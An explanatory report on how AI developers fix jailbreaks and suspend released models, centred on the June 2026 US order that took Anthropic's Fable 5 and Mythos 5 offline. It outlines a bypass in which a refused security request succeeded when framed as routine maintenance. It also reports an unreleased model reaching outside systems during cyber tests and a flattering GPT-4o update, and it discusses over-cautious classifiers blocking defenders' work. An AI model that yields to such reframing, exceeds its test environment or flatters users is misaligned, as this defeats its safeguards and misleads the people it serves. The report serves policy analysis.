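OpenAI attributes GPT-6 Astra's greater resistance to jailbreaks to training techniques that arrived about eight weeks after GPT-5.6 Sol's general release. That would be a long time to leave a serious jailbreak unfixed. Retraining can also make a model too cautious, as happened with GPT-5.4 in biology. When a problem is urgent, a developer will usually do better to change a classifier first, then use what it learns to train the next model.

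### Published repair times

Developers rarely publish how long a repair took, and the few available figures cover quite different problems.

| Problem | Repair | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Two flaws that let an attacker take control of a ChatGPT Agent session | Changes to the product | One business day after CAISI's report |
| A way to misuse the temporary computers on which ChatGPT Agent runs | Changes to the product | Within two weeks of the report |
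| New attacks on Sangfor's classifier | Retrained classifier | 16–24 hours, including confirmation by staff |
| The Amazon technique for Fable 5 | New classifier | At most 18 days after the export-control order |

The fastest repair dealt with conventional software flaws combined with an attack on the agent. OpenAI could fix these without training a model to recognise harmful requests. The two-week figure comes from a press release by Aurascape, the security company that reported the problem. Sangfor's time excludes the period before the attack was noticed and any final review before release. Anthropic had to satisfy the US government as well as its own engineers.

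These cases suggest that a developer can often train a new classifier within days once it has good examples. They don't show how long a typical jailbreak remains usable, and nobody has published a representative set of repair times.

### When these measures are not enough

Sometimes the developer has no quick fix, perhaps because the weakness comes from how the model learned to refuse, or because the developer cannot generate good training examples, as Sangfor found. The developer can still block the whole subject for a while. This works for a subject such as virology, which few customers need, but blocking all programming would take away much of what people pay for.

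Developers have little time for a repair once a universal jailbreak is public. Peng and colleagues point out that rapid response works best when each failure does little harm and an attacker needs help over a long period. Someone who needs months of advice on a weapon would lose access when the developer blocked the jailbreak, but someone who needs only one piece of malicious code could get it in the first hour, before even a 16-hour repair was finished.

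A developer may also be unable to tell which people are allowed to use a model. Its verification programmes cover a limited number of professionals who applied in advance, and it cannot check millions of ordinary users at short notice. When the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time.

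## The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026 and took both offline on the night of Friday 12 June, because the US Commerce Department had ordered it to keep the models from foreign nationals and it could not tell which of its users were foreign. Anthropic had argued against withdrawing the models earlier that Friday. The department lifted its order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

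### Relations before the launch

Anthropic and the Trump administration had already fallen out over a military contract. The Pentagon wanted to use the company's models for "any lawful purpose", while Anthropic wanted to rule out autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) recounts that after the talks failed, the administration told federal agencies to stop using the models. It also labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which barred defence contractors from using the models in Pentagon work.

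Anthropic and the administration later disagreed about who could use Mythos. Anthropic had given the earlier Mythos model to 12 partners in April and then to about 40 more companies. The administration approved a further list of 111 organisations, many of them abroad, but Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 others. Officials suspected that one of these, a South Korean telecommunications company, had ties to China. Some news reports identified the company as SK Telecom, which denied having such ties.

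Anthropic cut the company off when the government asked. *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration's Anthropic restrictions* (Duncan, 2026) reports that officials had considered export controls at that point and then held off. Herrera and Nolan, citing the *Washington Post*, write that the National Security Agency was still pressing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out. This helps explain how the government could issue an order within a day of hearing from Amazon, and it suggests that Amazon's report was only part of the reason for the order.

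Sources close to Anthropic said the government knew about the launch in advance. One told Axios that the company had notified the government several times and met no objection. Another told Reuters that the government had approved the release, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

### How Amazon's report reached the government

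Amazon's researchers tested Fable 5 soon after its launch. According to Anthropic, they found a way of prompting the model that led it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one.

Herrera and Nolan report that Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the finding. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the government's response to Mythos because of the danger to banks. Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day. He also said he was worried about the hacking abilities of every developer's frontier models.

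Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) describes a more deliberate approach by Amazon, which called officials on Thursday night to share its report. At least five other companies called senior officials that night or the next morning. Axios does not name them or say what they had found, so it is hard to know how much the government relied on Amazon alone.

It is also unclear whose idea the testing was. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's model* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on Fable 5. Amazon has said publicly that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it does not share the details. It has not publicly argued that the finding justified an export ban. Amazon had a good deal to lose from a ban because it had at least $13 billion invested in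 Anthropic.

### The order of 12 June

Officials and Anthropic give different accounts of what happened on Friday before the order arrived.

| | Administration officials | Anthropic's side |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Officials spent hours early on Friday asking the company to act | A call at 1 p.m. Eastern time was the first mention of a national security threat |
| Demand | Fix the bypass or withdraw the model | Take both models offline within 90 minutes |
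| Response | Chief executive Dario Amodei refused | Company leaders explained that the bypass was simple and possible with other models |

The officials' version comes partly from unnamed people who spoke to Axios and partly from a post on X by David Sacks, a White House adviser. *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) summarises the post. The report of a 90-minute deadline also comes from an unnamed source.

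If the deadline was real, Anthropic could hardly have fixed the bypass in time, since even Sangfor's automated system needs about 16 hours to retrain a much simpler classifier. But Anthropic could have voluntarily paused access while it worked on a fix. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have come if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

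President Trump approved the decision, according to a *Wall Street Journal* account relayed in the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*. The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, which reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m., told the company to get a licence before providing either model to any foreign country or foreign person. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carries Bloomberg's report, says he threatened criminal and civil penalties and set no end date.

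The restriction also applied inside the United States. Under US export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreign national can count as exporting it, even if that person is in the country. Anthropic would therefore have had to exclude some of its own employees as well as foreign customers.

Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that evening, that complying required it to disable both models for everyone. The claim that it could not check users' nationality in real time rests on the company's own account of its systems, but it is plausible because an email address and a payment card do not establish citizenship.

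Mythos 5 had far fewer users, and Anthropic had already vetted the organisations they worked for. But even an American bank would have had to identify its foreign employees and stop them from using the model. Two weeks later, Lutnick exempted the foreign staff of approved organisations.

Users lost access to Fable 5 about four and a half hours after the letter arrived. Willison (2026) ran a program that sent the model a greeting roughly once a minute. The program received a normal reply at 9:57 p.m. Eastern time and an error at 9:59, with a suggestion to use Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's other models stayed online.

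Besides Anthropic, a US official confirmed the order in Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Bloomberg later published a copy of the letter that gave the order, according to Duncan. Lutnick wrote that there was a risk of military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere obtaining the models. He gave no facts to support this and did not describe the Amazon finding. Lawyers also questioned his use of export law, which the department had never applied to a commercial model in this way, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains.

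### Eighteen days of talks

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday 14 June and met Commerce officials on Monday. By Tuesday the talks had reached an impasse, according to Herrera and Nolan.

One obstacle in the talks was apparently the government's demand, which press accounts described as safeguards that nobody could bypass. No developer knows how to build these. A Wired summary reposted with *The Trump White House Is Over Anthropic's Dario Amodei* likewise reported that the White House wanted Anthropic to block all jailbreaks. Personal relations were another problem, and the administration found the talks easier after Amodei's cofounder Tom Brown took his place in the meetings.

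On 18 June, four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, asked Lutnick to explain the order. Legion, an Anthropic customer that makes litigation software, sued the government on 23 June, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026).

Lutnick partly relented on Friday 26 June. In a letter to Brown, quoted in Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, he cited "significant progress" in the talks and approved access to Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners". Reuters put their number at more than 100 companies and institutions, according to The State of AI. Fable 5 remained under the original restriction.

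Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) adds that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of approved organisations at any time. He had concluded that suitable safeguards were in place, but it was unclear to Axios how Anthropic had addressed the government's concerns.

The government thus allowed the model with fewer safeguards to return first. This makes sense if officials trusted a list of known users more than Fable 5's classifiers. They could decide which organisations had access to Mythos 5, but they would have to rely on Anthropic to stop members of the public from getting dangerous help from Fable 5.

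On 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes his explanation, which refers to an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services worldwide on 1 July. The company said it would restore the model on the Amazon, Google and Microsoft cloud platforms as quickly as possible, and was still negotiating wider access to Mythos 5 for its other partners.

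### Claims of a second shutdown in July

The government did not order Fable 5 offline again in July. The mistaken belief that it did probably comes from a change in how Anthropic charged for the model.

When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic let most paying subscribers use it for up to half of their weekly allowance until 7 July, after which they would have to buy usage credits. Android Authority's *Fable 5's second act on Claude ends today* (2026) described this as another restriction, but made clear that it was Anthropic's own decision. Anthropic responded to complaints by extending subscribers' access to 12 July, and one of its engineers said the company hoped to return Fable 5 to the standard plans when it had enough computing capacity.

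Customers could still use the model by paying for credits. To someone on a monthly plan, the change may have felt like losing the model a second time, but it was unrelated to jailbreaks or export controls.

### Anthropic's comparison tests

Anthropic's main technical argument was that the Amazon researchers had obtained nothing from Fable 5 that an attacker couldn't get elsewhere. On the day of the order, it said it had reproduced the results with publicly available models, including GPT-5.5, without a jailbreak. It gave fuller results on 30 June.

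| Model | Named as finding the same flaws | Reproduced the one exploit demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5.5 | Yes | Yes |
| Kimi K2.7 | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5.4 | Not named | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Not named | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Not named | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Not named | Yes |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Not named | Yes |

Anthropic gave only examples of the models that found the flaws, so a model marked "not named" may also have found them. It said that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration of the exploit. These included Haiku 4.5, one of the company's small, cheap models, so the exploit can't have been very difficult.

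If these results are right, removing Fable 5 did little to stop anyone from repeating what Amazon had done. Kimi K2.7 comes from a Chinese company, so a US order to Anthropic could not affect it.

However, Anthropic ran the tests itself and had a large commercial interest in the outcome. It did not publish how many attempts each model needed, how many false alarms each raised, or how much help each received in finding the right part of the code. These details matter because a model that finds a flaw on the first try is more useful to an attacker than one that finds it once in fifty tries. Someone with a copy of Amazon's report could check the results fairly easily, but neither Amazon nor the government appears to have published it.

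Anthropic's description of the finding also became slightly less favourable to the company. On 12 June, Anthropic mentioned a few minor, previously known flaws and suggested that the order was a misunderstanding. On 30 June, it acknowledged that the model had written exploit code in one case and called the technique a bypass of its safeguards. It still maintained that the technique exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos apart.

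### The new classifier

Anthropic trained a new safety classifier while the models were offline, working with the government and reviewing the evidence with Amazon. It reported that the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest Fable 5 may provide information that is not detailed enough to help an attacker.

The 99% figure applies only to the specific technique in Amazon's report. Anthropic gave no figure for variants of that technique, or for how many more harmless requests the classifier would block. It said only that false positives would increase during routine coding and debugging, which is much of what programmers use the model for.

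CAISI, a government testing centre, is part of the Commerce Department, which had issued the order. Anthropic says CAISI praised both the old and the new safeguards. If that is accurate, the department's own specialists thought highly of the safeguards that its Secretary had found inadequate. But safeguards can be very strong overall and still have a gap that worries officials, and CAISI's full evaluation isn't public.

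The repair also fell well short of the demand that no jailbreak should work. The government eventually accepted a fix for one technique and promises about future models.

### Commitments to the government

Anthropic published four commitments when it announced Fable 5's return. Two of them, described earlier, were to give government testers early access and to warn promptly about serious jailbreaks. The other two were to share the safeguards it builds in response to a jailbreak, so that officials can test them independently, and to take part in a federal clearinghouse for software flaws, which an executive order of 2 June had called for.

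Under the third commitment, Anthropic will provide computing power for official tests and research and set up teams to work on the government's AI security priorities. Under the fourth, it will help develop a voluntary security standard for all frontier developers, partly by contributing tests and tools that the government can use on other companies' models.

DW, citing a letter seen by Reuters, reports that Lutnick lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed to detect and address security risks proactively and to cooperate with the government. These promises were at least part of the settlement. An outsider would have trouble telling whether Anthropic had kept them, because it says some continue work it was already doing, and its announcement sets no deadlines or amounts of computing power.

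### The argument for the order

Sacks made the most detailed public defence of the order the day after it was issued. He wrote that a partner trusted by both sides had found a way past the safeguards separating the public model from the hacking abilities of Mythos. He argued that Anthropic had itself wanted Mythos regulated like a cyberweapon, so it could not call a bypass minor if it gave people access to those abilities. In his view, the company had put keeping its product online ahead of safety. He said the administration had acted reluctantly and wanted Fable 5 available again once Anthropic had fixed the problem.

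Other officials focused on the company's attitude. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) quotes one who blamed its "recklessness", and a source told Axios that Anthropic had been overconfident. Officials who spoke to Politico called the controls a last resort.

The officials also had a reason for treating Anthropic differently from its competitors. One told Axios that no other model then available was as capable as Mythos, and that any future model at that level would have to go through the administration. On this view, the danger was that the technique might also work on harder targets, which Anthropic's comparison tests did not cover.

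This is a reasonable worry, but the public evidence doesn't show that it was true of the Amazon technique. We Got This Covered reported that a senior White House official said the National Security Agency had verified Amazon's findings. That would establish that the technique worked, which Anthropic had accepted by the end of June, but not that it could make Fable 5 find flaws that other models couldn't, or plan a whole attack.

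A more serious allegation concerned China. According to Nolan, Semafor cited unnamed sources in reporting that the government suspected a China-linked group of having used the jailbreak. Tom's Hardware summarises Semafor's report as a suspicion that such a group had gained access to Mythos, which could have happened without a jailbreak. Semafor did not know what evidence the government had. Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak. If a foreign group was using the technique, the case for acting within hours would be much stronger, but nothing made public since has confirmed that one was.

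Some lawyers saw nothing strange about applying export controls to a model. Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, argues that these controls have always covered software and other intangible technology, and that a frontier model is the sort of dual-use capability they exist to govern. This argument supports the government's use of export controls if officials were right about the danger.

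### Katie Moussouris's reading of the report

Few people outside the companies and the government have seen Amazon's report. Anthropic gave it to Katie Moussouris, the bug bounty pioneer who runs the security firm Luta Security, and asked for her opinion. She believed at the time that she was the only outside expert who had read it.

In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Moussouris describes the behaviour as ordinary defensive work. The researchers used software with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused an openly security-related request but helped when the researchers framed the task as routine maintenance. They then needed several manual steps to produce scripts for testing the repairs. She argues that defenders need this help and that the finding should never have led to an export control.

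Her account agrees with Anthropic's on the important points. It also suggests that the finding was limited, because spotting a documented or planted flaw is weaker evidence of danger than discovering an unknown one in widely used software. Kahn (2026), writing in Fortune, likewise concluded from her description that the technique had not unlocked Mythos's most powerful ability, which is to find several flaws and combine them into a complete attack without human help.

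This was a minor bypass, although Moussouris says it was not one at all. By her own account, the safeguards stopped one request but let through another that led to much the same information. Her stronger argument is that Anthropic perhaps should not have been blocking such work in the first place.

She also predicted that any fix would make the model worse for defenders. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she cited Anthropic's admission about false positives as proof. The new classifier does block the reported technique, so some fix was possible, but it had the drawback she predicted.

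About 100 security professionals signed an open letter, organised by former Facebook security chief Alex Stamos, calling on the government to lift the controls. They argued that Fable 5 was good at finding and exploiting flaws but not uniquely good, and that defenders were losing a valuable tool while Chinese models improved. The signatories know the field well, and many of them use these models at work. But hardly any of them had read Amazon's report, so their letter is better evidence about the general state of AI hacking tools than about this jailbreak.

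### Whether politics played a part

Many observers suspected that the administration was punishing a company it disliked. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave them some reason to when he celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic. Lawfare described one view in which the government's action looks like an overreaction at best and part of a vindictive campaign at worst. It noted that the government reportedly had no plans to impose similar controls on models with comparable hacking abilities.

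The government's two actions against Anthropic were also an odd combination. According to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), the Pentagon considered the company too dangerous for the government to use, and the Commerce Department now considered its models too dangerous for foreigners.

Sacks and a White House official denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute, though the official said in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) that Anthropic had communicated badly in both cases. Dean Ball, the former White House adviser who had criticised Fable 5's hidden restrictions, said he could not tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security.

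Anthropic's decision to consult Moussouris probably didn't prompt the administration's order, though that is a popular version of the political explanation. Techdirt's *Apparently The Real Reason Anthropic's Models Are Offline* claimed that it did, because officials regarded her as a "radical Democrat". However, the Axios article on which Techdirt relied places the officials' anger about her after the models had gone offline. The anger may have made the talks harder, but it can't explain an order that had already been issued.

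A later court ruling gave the suspicion some indirect support. On 27 August, federal judge Rita Lin ruled that the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic was unlawful and had violated the company's constitutional rights, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). She wrote that invoking national security was no "blank check to punish and retaliate". Her ruling concerned a different decision by a different department, so it doesn't settle why Lutnick acted, but it makes it harder to dismiss the idea that parts of the administration were willing to use national security powers against Anthropic for other reasons.

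There is also evidence that the order was not purely retaliation. It followed a real warning from a company with billions invested in Anthropic, and Lutnick withdrew the order within three weeks. The administration also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 later that month. Distrust probably made officials less willing to accept Anthropic's assurances and quicker to use a drastic measure, but it probably wasn't the only reason for the order.

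Critics could object to how the government had acted without believing that its motive was political. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a transparent legal process based on technical facts. In a statement published by MacKenzie, Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that supports AI regulation, called for clear rules applied to every company without favour.

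In a letter that Rep. Liccardo's office published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), the four House members asked the government to justify its decision by disclosing the technical tests behind the finding of risk and the names of the bodies that had carried them out. They also asked whether other available models had the same abilities, when officials first raised their concerns with Anthropic, and whether the company had a chance to fix the problem before the order. They wanted answers by 26 June. Amazon's report and the government's tests would answer most of the technical questions, but the public still has only descriptions of them from people involved in the dispute.

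## On what grounds access is suspended

Anthropic took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline because the US government had ordered it to restrict them. Developers more often limit access on their own initiative, usually by switching off one feature.

| Ground | Who decides | Voluntary? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government order | A ministry or regulator | No | The Commerce Department's order of June 2026 |
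| The developer's own safety policy | Its executives | Yes, unless a law obliges the company to follow the policy it has published | OpenAI's refusal to release GPT-6.1 Astra |
| Harm already happening, with no quick fix | The developer | Yes | Limits on Grok's image editing in January 2026 |
| Legal or reputational exposure | The developer | Yes, often under pressure | The removal of ChatGPT's browsing feature in July 2023 |

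Several grounds may apply at once, and it can be hard to tell whether a company was ordered to suspend access or chose to. The June order, for instance, did not itself require Anthropic to block Americans. A company that removes a feature while prosecutors are investigating it acts voluntarily only in a narrow legal sense.

### Features that developers switched off

In 2023, OpenAI let ChatGPT subscribers try a feature that read web pages. Some found that ChatGPT might reproduce a paywalled article if they asked for the page's full text. OpenAI disabled the feature on 3 July, saying it wanted to do right by content owners. It restored the feature on 27 September, by which time websites could tell OpenAI's software not to access them. The paywalls that users had got around belonged to the publishers, and those at risk were the publishers and OpenAI, which could expect copyright claims.

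OpenAI's video app Sora required consent before users could depict a living person, but it allowed videos of historical figures. In October 2025, after users made degrading clips of Martin Luther King Jr. that its rules allowed, OpenAI changed the rules. It paused videos of King at his estate's request and let the representatives of other recently deceased public figures ask for the same. A few days later, it promised stronger protection for performers because videos using the actor Bryan Cranston's voice and likeness without his consent had got past its existing consent rule.

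The harm from Grok was much more serious. Around the start of 2026, users of X had Grok edit photographs of real women, and in some cases children, to show them undressed or in revealing clothes. Many needed no jailbreak. On 9 January the company restricted image requests made through Grok's account on X to paying subscribers, which reduced the number of people who could make these edits but let subscribers continue. About five days later, X announced that it would block edits that put real people in revealing clothing, including edits requested by subscribers. Reuters journalists still obtained sexualised images from Grok after that.

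Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok around 10 January, before the company's second attempt at safeguards. Both restored access within weeks, after X had promised or introduced further safeguards. The blocks also cut off people who used Grok for ordinary purposes.

Two other well-known withdrawals were responses to faults that users could encounter without bypassing any safeguard. Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people in February 2024 because it produced historically inaccurate pictures, such as racially diverse German soldiers of the Nazi era. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily.

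| Case | Trigger | Scope | Duration | Condition for return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT browsing, 2023 | Users read paywalled text | One feature | 86 days | A fix for the copying |
| Sora, 2025 | Degrading or unauthorised videos of real people | Videos of King; stricter consent checks for performers | No end date given | Stronger safeguards, with a veto for estates |
| Grok, 2026 | Sexual images of real people | Free users first, then one kind of edit for everybody | No end date given | None, since the company presented the ban on such edits as a lasting rule |
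| Fable 5, 2026 | A reported bypass, then a government order | The whole model, for all users | 19 days | Withdrawal of the order |
| Gemini's images of people, 2024 | Inaccurate pictures | One kind of image | About six months | Better accuracy |
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | Excessive flattery | One version of the model | Permanent | None; users went back to the previous version |

In every case except Fable 5, the developer could remove the problem while keeping the model available. Fable 5 was also one of the quickest to return. A developer can leave browsing or pictures of people switched off for months while most customers keep working, so it has less reason to hurry.

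After Fable 5 returned, the most prominent pauses affected models the public had never used. OpenAI suspended its largest planned reinforcement learning run after an unreleased model reached outside systems during cybersecurity tests, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model learns from rewarded attempts. Up to early December 2026, there appears to have been no second case of a developer taking a released frontier model offline over a bypass.

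### The range of responses in "Deployment Corrections"

Nearly three years before the June order, *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) set out how a developer might restrict a model after release. The three researchers, at a think tank called the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, borrowed much of their approach from the way security teams respond to break-ins. They divided the possible restrictions into five classes, which also describe most of what developers have done since.

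| Class | What the developer can do | A later example |
|---|---|---|
| User-based restrictions | Block certain people or groups, or admit only approved ones | The government's list of organisations allowed to use Mythos 5 |
| Access frequency limits | Cap prompts, users or the number of applications built on the model | Limits on requests per account |
| Capability or feature restrictions | Filter answers, or limit how much text the model can consider at once | New classifiers for Fable 5 |
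| Use case restrictions | Forbid high-stakes uses, or cut the model off from tools such as web browsing | Anthropic's ban on extortion in every tier of verified access |
| Shutdown | Remove the model from the market, cut the power to its computers, destroy it, or forbid its return without independent review | The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |

A developer can combine a limit on use with exemptions for certain customers. In one of the paper's fictional scenarios, a company raises the number of prompts that customers may send per hour, and people then use the model in a campaign to destabilise a small country's government. The company restores the old limit for everybody except customers such as emergency services. It lifts the limit several months later, once it has identified the attackers and improved its tracking.

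In another scenario, somebody leaks a powerful model, and attackers use it to write prompts that defeat a second company's filters. The second company can't fix the filters quickly enough, and its model is giving out dangerous biological information. It decides against keeping the service open for approved customers because the attackers might hack those customers' accounts. In June 2026, by contrast, the Commerce Department let approved organisations return to Mythos 5 first.

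Most of the paper's advice concerns what to do before anything goes wrong. The developer should:

- work out which disasters its model could contribute to, and which weaknesses would make them possible;
- set thresholds that trigger a restriction, some automatically and others after a person has considered the evidence;
- write a response plan that names who may make each decision;
- arrange something for customers to fall back on, especially where lives depend on the service;
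- state in its contracts that it may restrict access, so that customers expect it;
- get cloud companies and other partners to adopt the same procedures.

O'Brien and colleagues also want one team to be responsible for the whole process. They suggest something like a security operations centre, which many large companies staff around the clock to watch for attacks.

Anthropic had made some of these preparations by June 2026, and its customers could switch to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. But the government demanded a user-based restriction, and Anthropic lacked the user information to carry one out. The paper had anticipated part of this difficulty, observing that a developer can identify its paying customers more easily than the people who use those customers' products, and that identifying the second group would require identity checks and data-sharing. Without those, a developer ordered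 to exclude some users may have to suspend access for all of them.

The paper doesn't cover open-weight models, because their developers can't enforce these restrictions. It deals mainly with catastrophic risks, roughly those that could kill millions of people or severely disrupt society, but accepts that a company might shut down a model for less serious harms. It cites Microsoft, which removed its chatbot Tay after 16 hours for toxic messages, and Meta, which withdrew its science model Galactica after three days for making things up. Few people depended on either model by then. The paper raises the concern that companies would hesitate more once other businesses had built products on a model.

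### What developers have promised

Most large developers have published a policy on severe risks. The nonprofit METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared twelve of these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found that nine contained conditions for halting deployment. Most of the wording concerns whether to release a model in the first place, rather than whether to suspend one already released.

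| Policy | Operative words | What they commit the company to after release |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (May 2025, since replaced) | "we will de-deploy the model" | Withdrawal, if a model lacked the required safeguards and temporary measures were not enough |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | "would strongly consider pausing development and/or deployment" | To think seriously about a pause |
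| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | "the model is not deployed unless additional mitigation measures are implemented" | To investigate and contain incidents, by means it chooses |
| Google, version 3.1 (April 2026) | safeguards "may be updated as a result of post-market monitoring" | To review new evidence, with no promise of withdrawal |
| Microsoft (as of December 2025) | "we will pause development and deployment" | A pause if it can't sufficiently reduce a risk, though the wording leaves open whether a live model must come down |
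| Amazon (as of December 2025) | "we will not deploy the model" | Little, since the promise is about release |

Anthropic's old policy came closest to a rule for suspending access. If a model needed stronger safeguards than it had, the company would first try temporary measures, such as blocking certain answers or using a weaker model for one subject. If those failed, it would replace the model with a less capable one until the safeguards were ready. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, Anthropic had promised since the policy's first version to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level of capability.

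Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weaker protections, the world could end up less safe, because the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its influence and its ability to do safety research. In April, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought it should, and called the change minor (Anthropic, 2026).

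A weakness of Anthropic's argument about competitors is that every company can wait for the others to act first. Grading a jailbreak against what competitors' models allow has the same weakness. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) explicitly allows the company to consider whether other public models are equally capable and less well protected when it decides whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable. If they are, Google's own model probably adds little risk.

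Anthropic still makes a firmer promise in one case, when it clearly leads its competitors with a "highly capable" model. It will then delay development and deployment as needed until it can strongly argue that it has contained the catastrophic risk. But the policy uses "highly capable" for models that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or that dramatically speed up AI progress. Helping people break into computers doesn't by itself qualify a model. None of the policy's four capability thresholds is specifically about hacking, so the policy would have given Anthropic little guidance on Amazon's report.

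The decision also rests with the company's own leaders. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final judgement. If Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on what competitors are doing, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must also approve. At OpenAI, the chief executive or someone the chief executive names has the final say and may accept whatever risk remains.

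OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to satisfy Californian and European law. Under the framework, when OpenAI approves a model, it records why it considers the risks acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning might fail. Those conditions could serve as triggers for suspending access, and a universal jailbreak could be one of them. The framework doesn't require OpenAI to withdraw the model if such a condition occurs, and it doesn't disclose which conditions the company has recorded.

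xAI, now SpaceXAI, made a more explicit commitment in its 2025 risk framework. It said it would temporarily shut down a system if leaving it running would unjustifiably raise the likelihood of a catastrophe. Grok's sexual images were harming people every day but were far below that threshold.

European rules go further than most of the companies' own policies. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed, allows a developer to keep a model on the market only if the developer has judged its systemic risks acceptable. If they are not, the code lists restricting, withdrawing and recalling the model among the steps to take "as necessary". The developer makes that judgement itself but must be able to defend it to the European Commission.

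California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, also makes published promises more binding by requiring large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. Anthropic has a separate document for this purpose, the Frontier Compliance Framework. The law's weakness is that developers decide how much to promise. A company that has promised to withdraw a model under certain conditions could break the law by leaving it online, while one that has promised only to consider a pause has much less to comply with.

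### Export controls and the doubts about using them

In June 2026, no US law gave the government a general power to recall an unsafe AI model. The Commerce Department probably based its order on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, its main authority over dual-use exports, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). That analysis was published before the text of the order became public.

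The act lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately that it needs a licence for a particular activity, in what exporters call an "is-informed" letter. The department has sent these letters fairly regularly to American makers of chips and chipmaking equipment, usually to stop sales to particular Chinese customers that might be involved in weapons of mass destruction. The letter to Anthropic covered every foreign national. Just Security described the type of letter as familiar but the breadth of this one as unprecedented.

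In the order that Bloomberg later published, Lutnick wrote about foreign military intelligence services, whereas Just Security had described a power concerned with weapons of mass destruction. Export rules separately restrict sales to military intelligence users in certain countries, so he may have had adequate authority. But a concern about the Chinese and Russian services would more naturally lead to a ban on them and on companies likely to act for them than to a ban that covers people like a Canadian nurse.

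It is also debatable whether a chatbot's user receives an export. Someone in Paris who asks Fable 5 a question gets an answer, but the model stays on a computer in a data centre. In advisory opinions going back to 2009, the Commerce Department treated providing remote computing power as a service outside the export rules. The government could reply that the answers themselves may contain controlled technology, or that remote use of a powerful model gives a foreign military much of the benefit of owning a copy. Neither reply is absurd, but no court has settled the matter.

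Even if the order was lawful, export controls are poorly suited to dealing with a jailbreak. They depend on who receives something and where that person comes from, but a jailbreak works as well for an American criminal as for a foreign one. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, it could have complied by excluding foreigners and leaving the bypass available to everyone else. The order protected Americans from American attackers only because Anthropic couldn't check nationality and so couldn't carry out the order as written.

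Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's advice to businesses, points out that a customer's software may send requests to a controlled model without anyone choosing to do so. For instance, a sales tool might automatically switch to the newest Claude model and send it a question from a foreign contractor. The firm advised businesses to trace such connections and to record when they cut access and which model they used instead.

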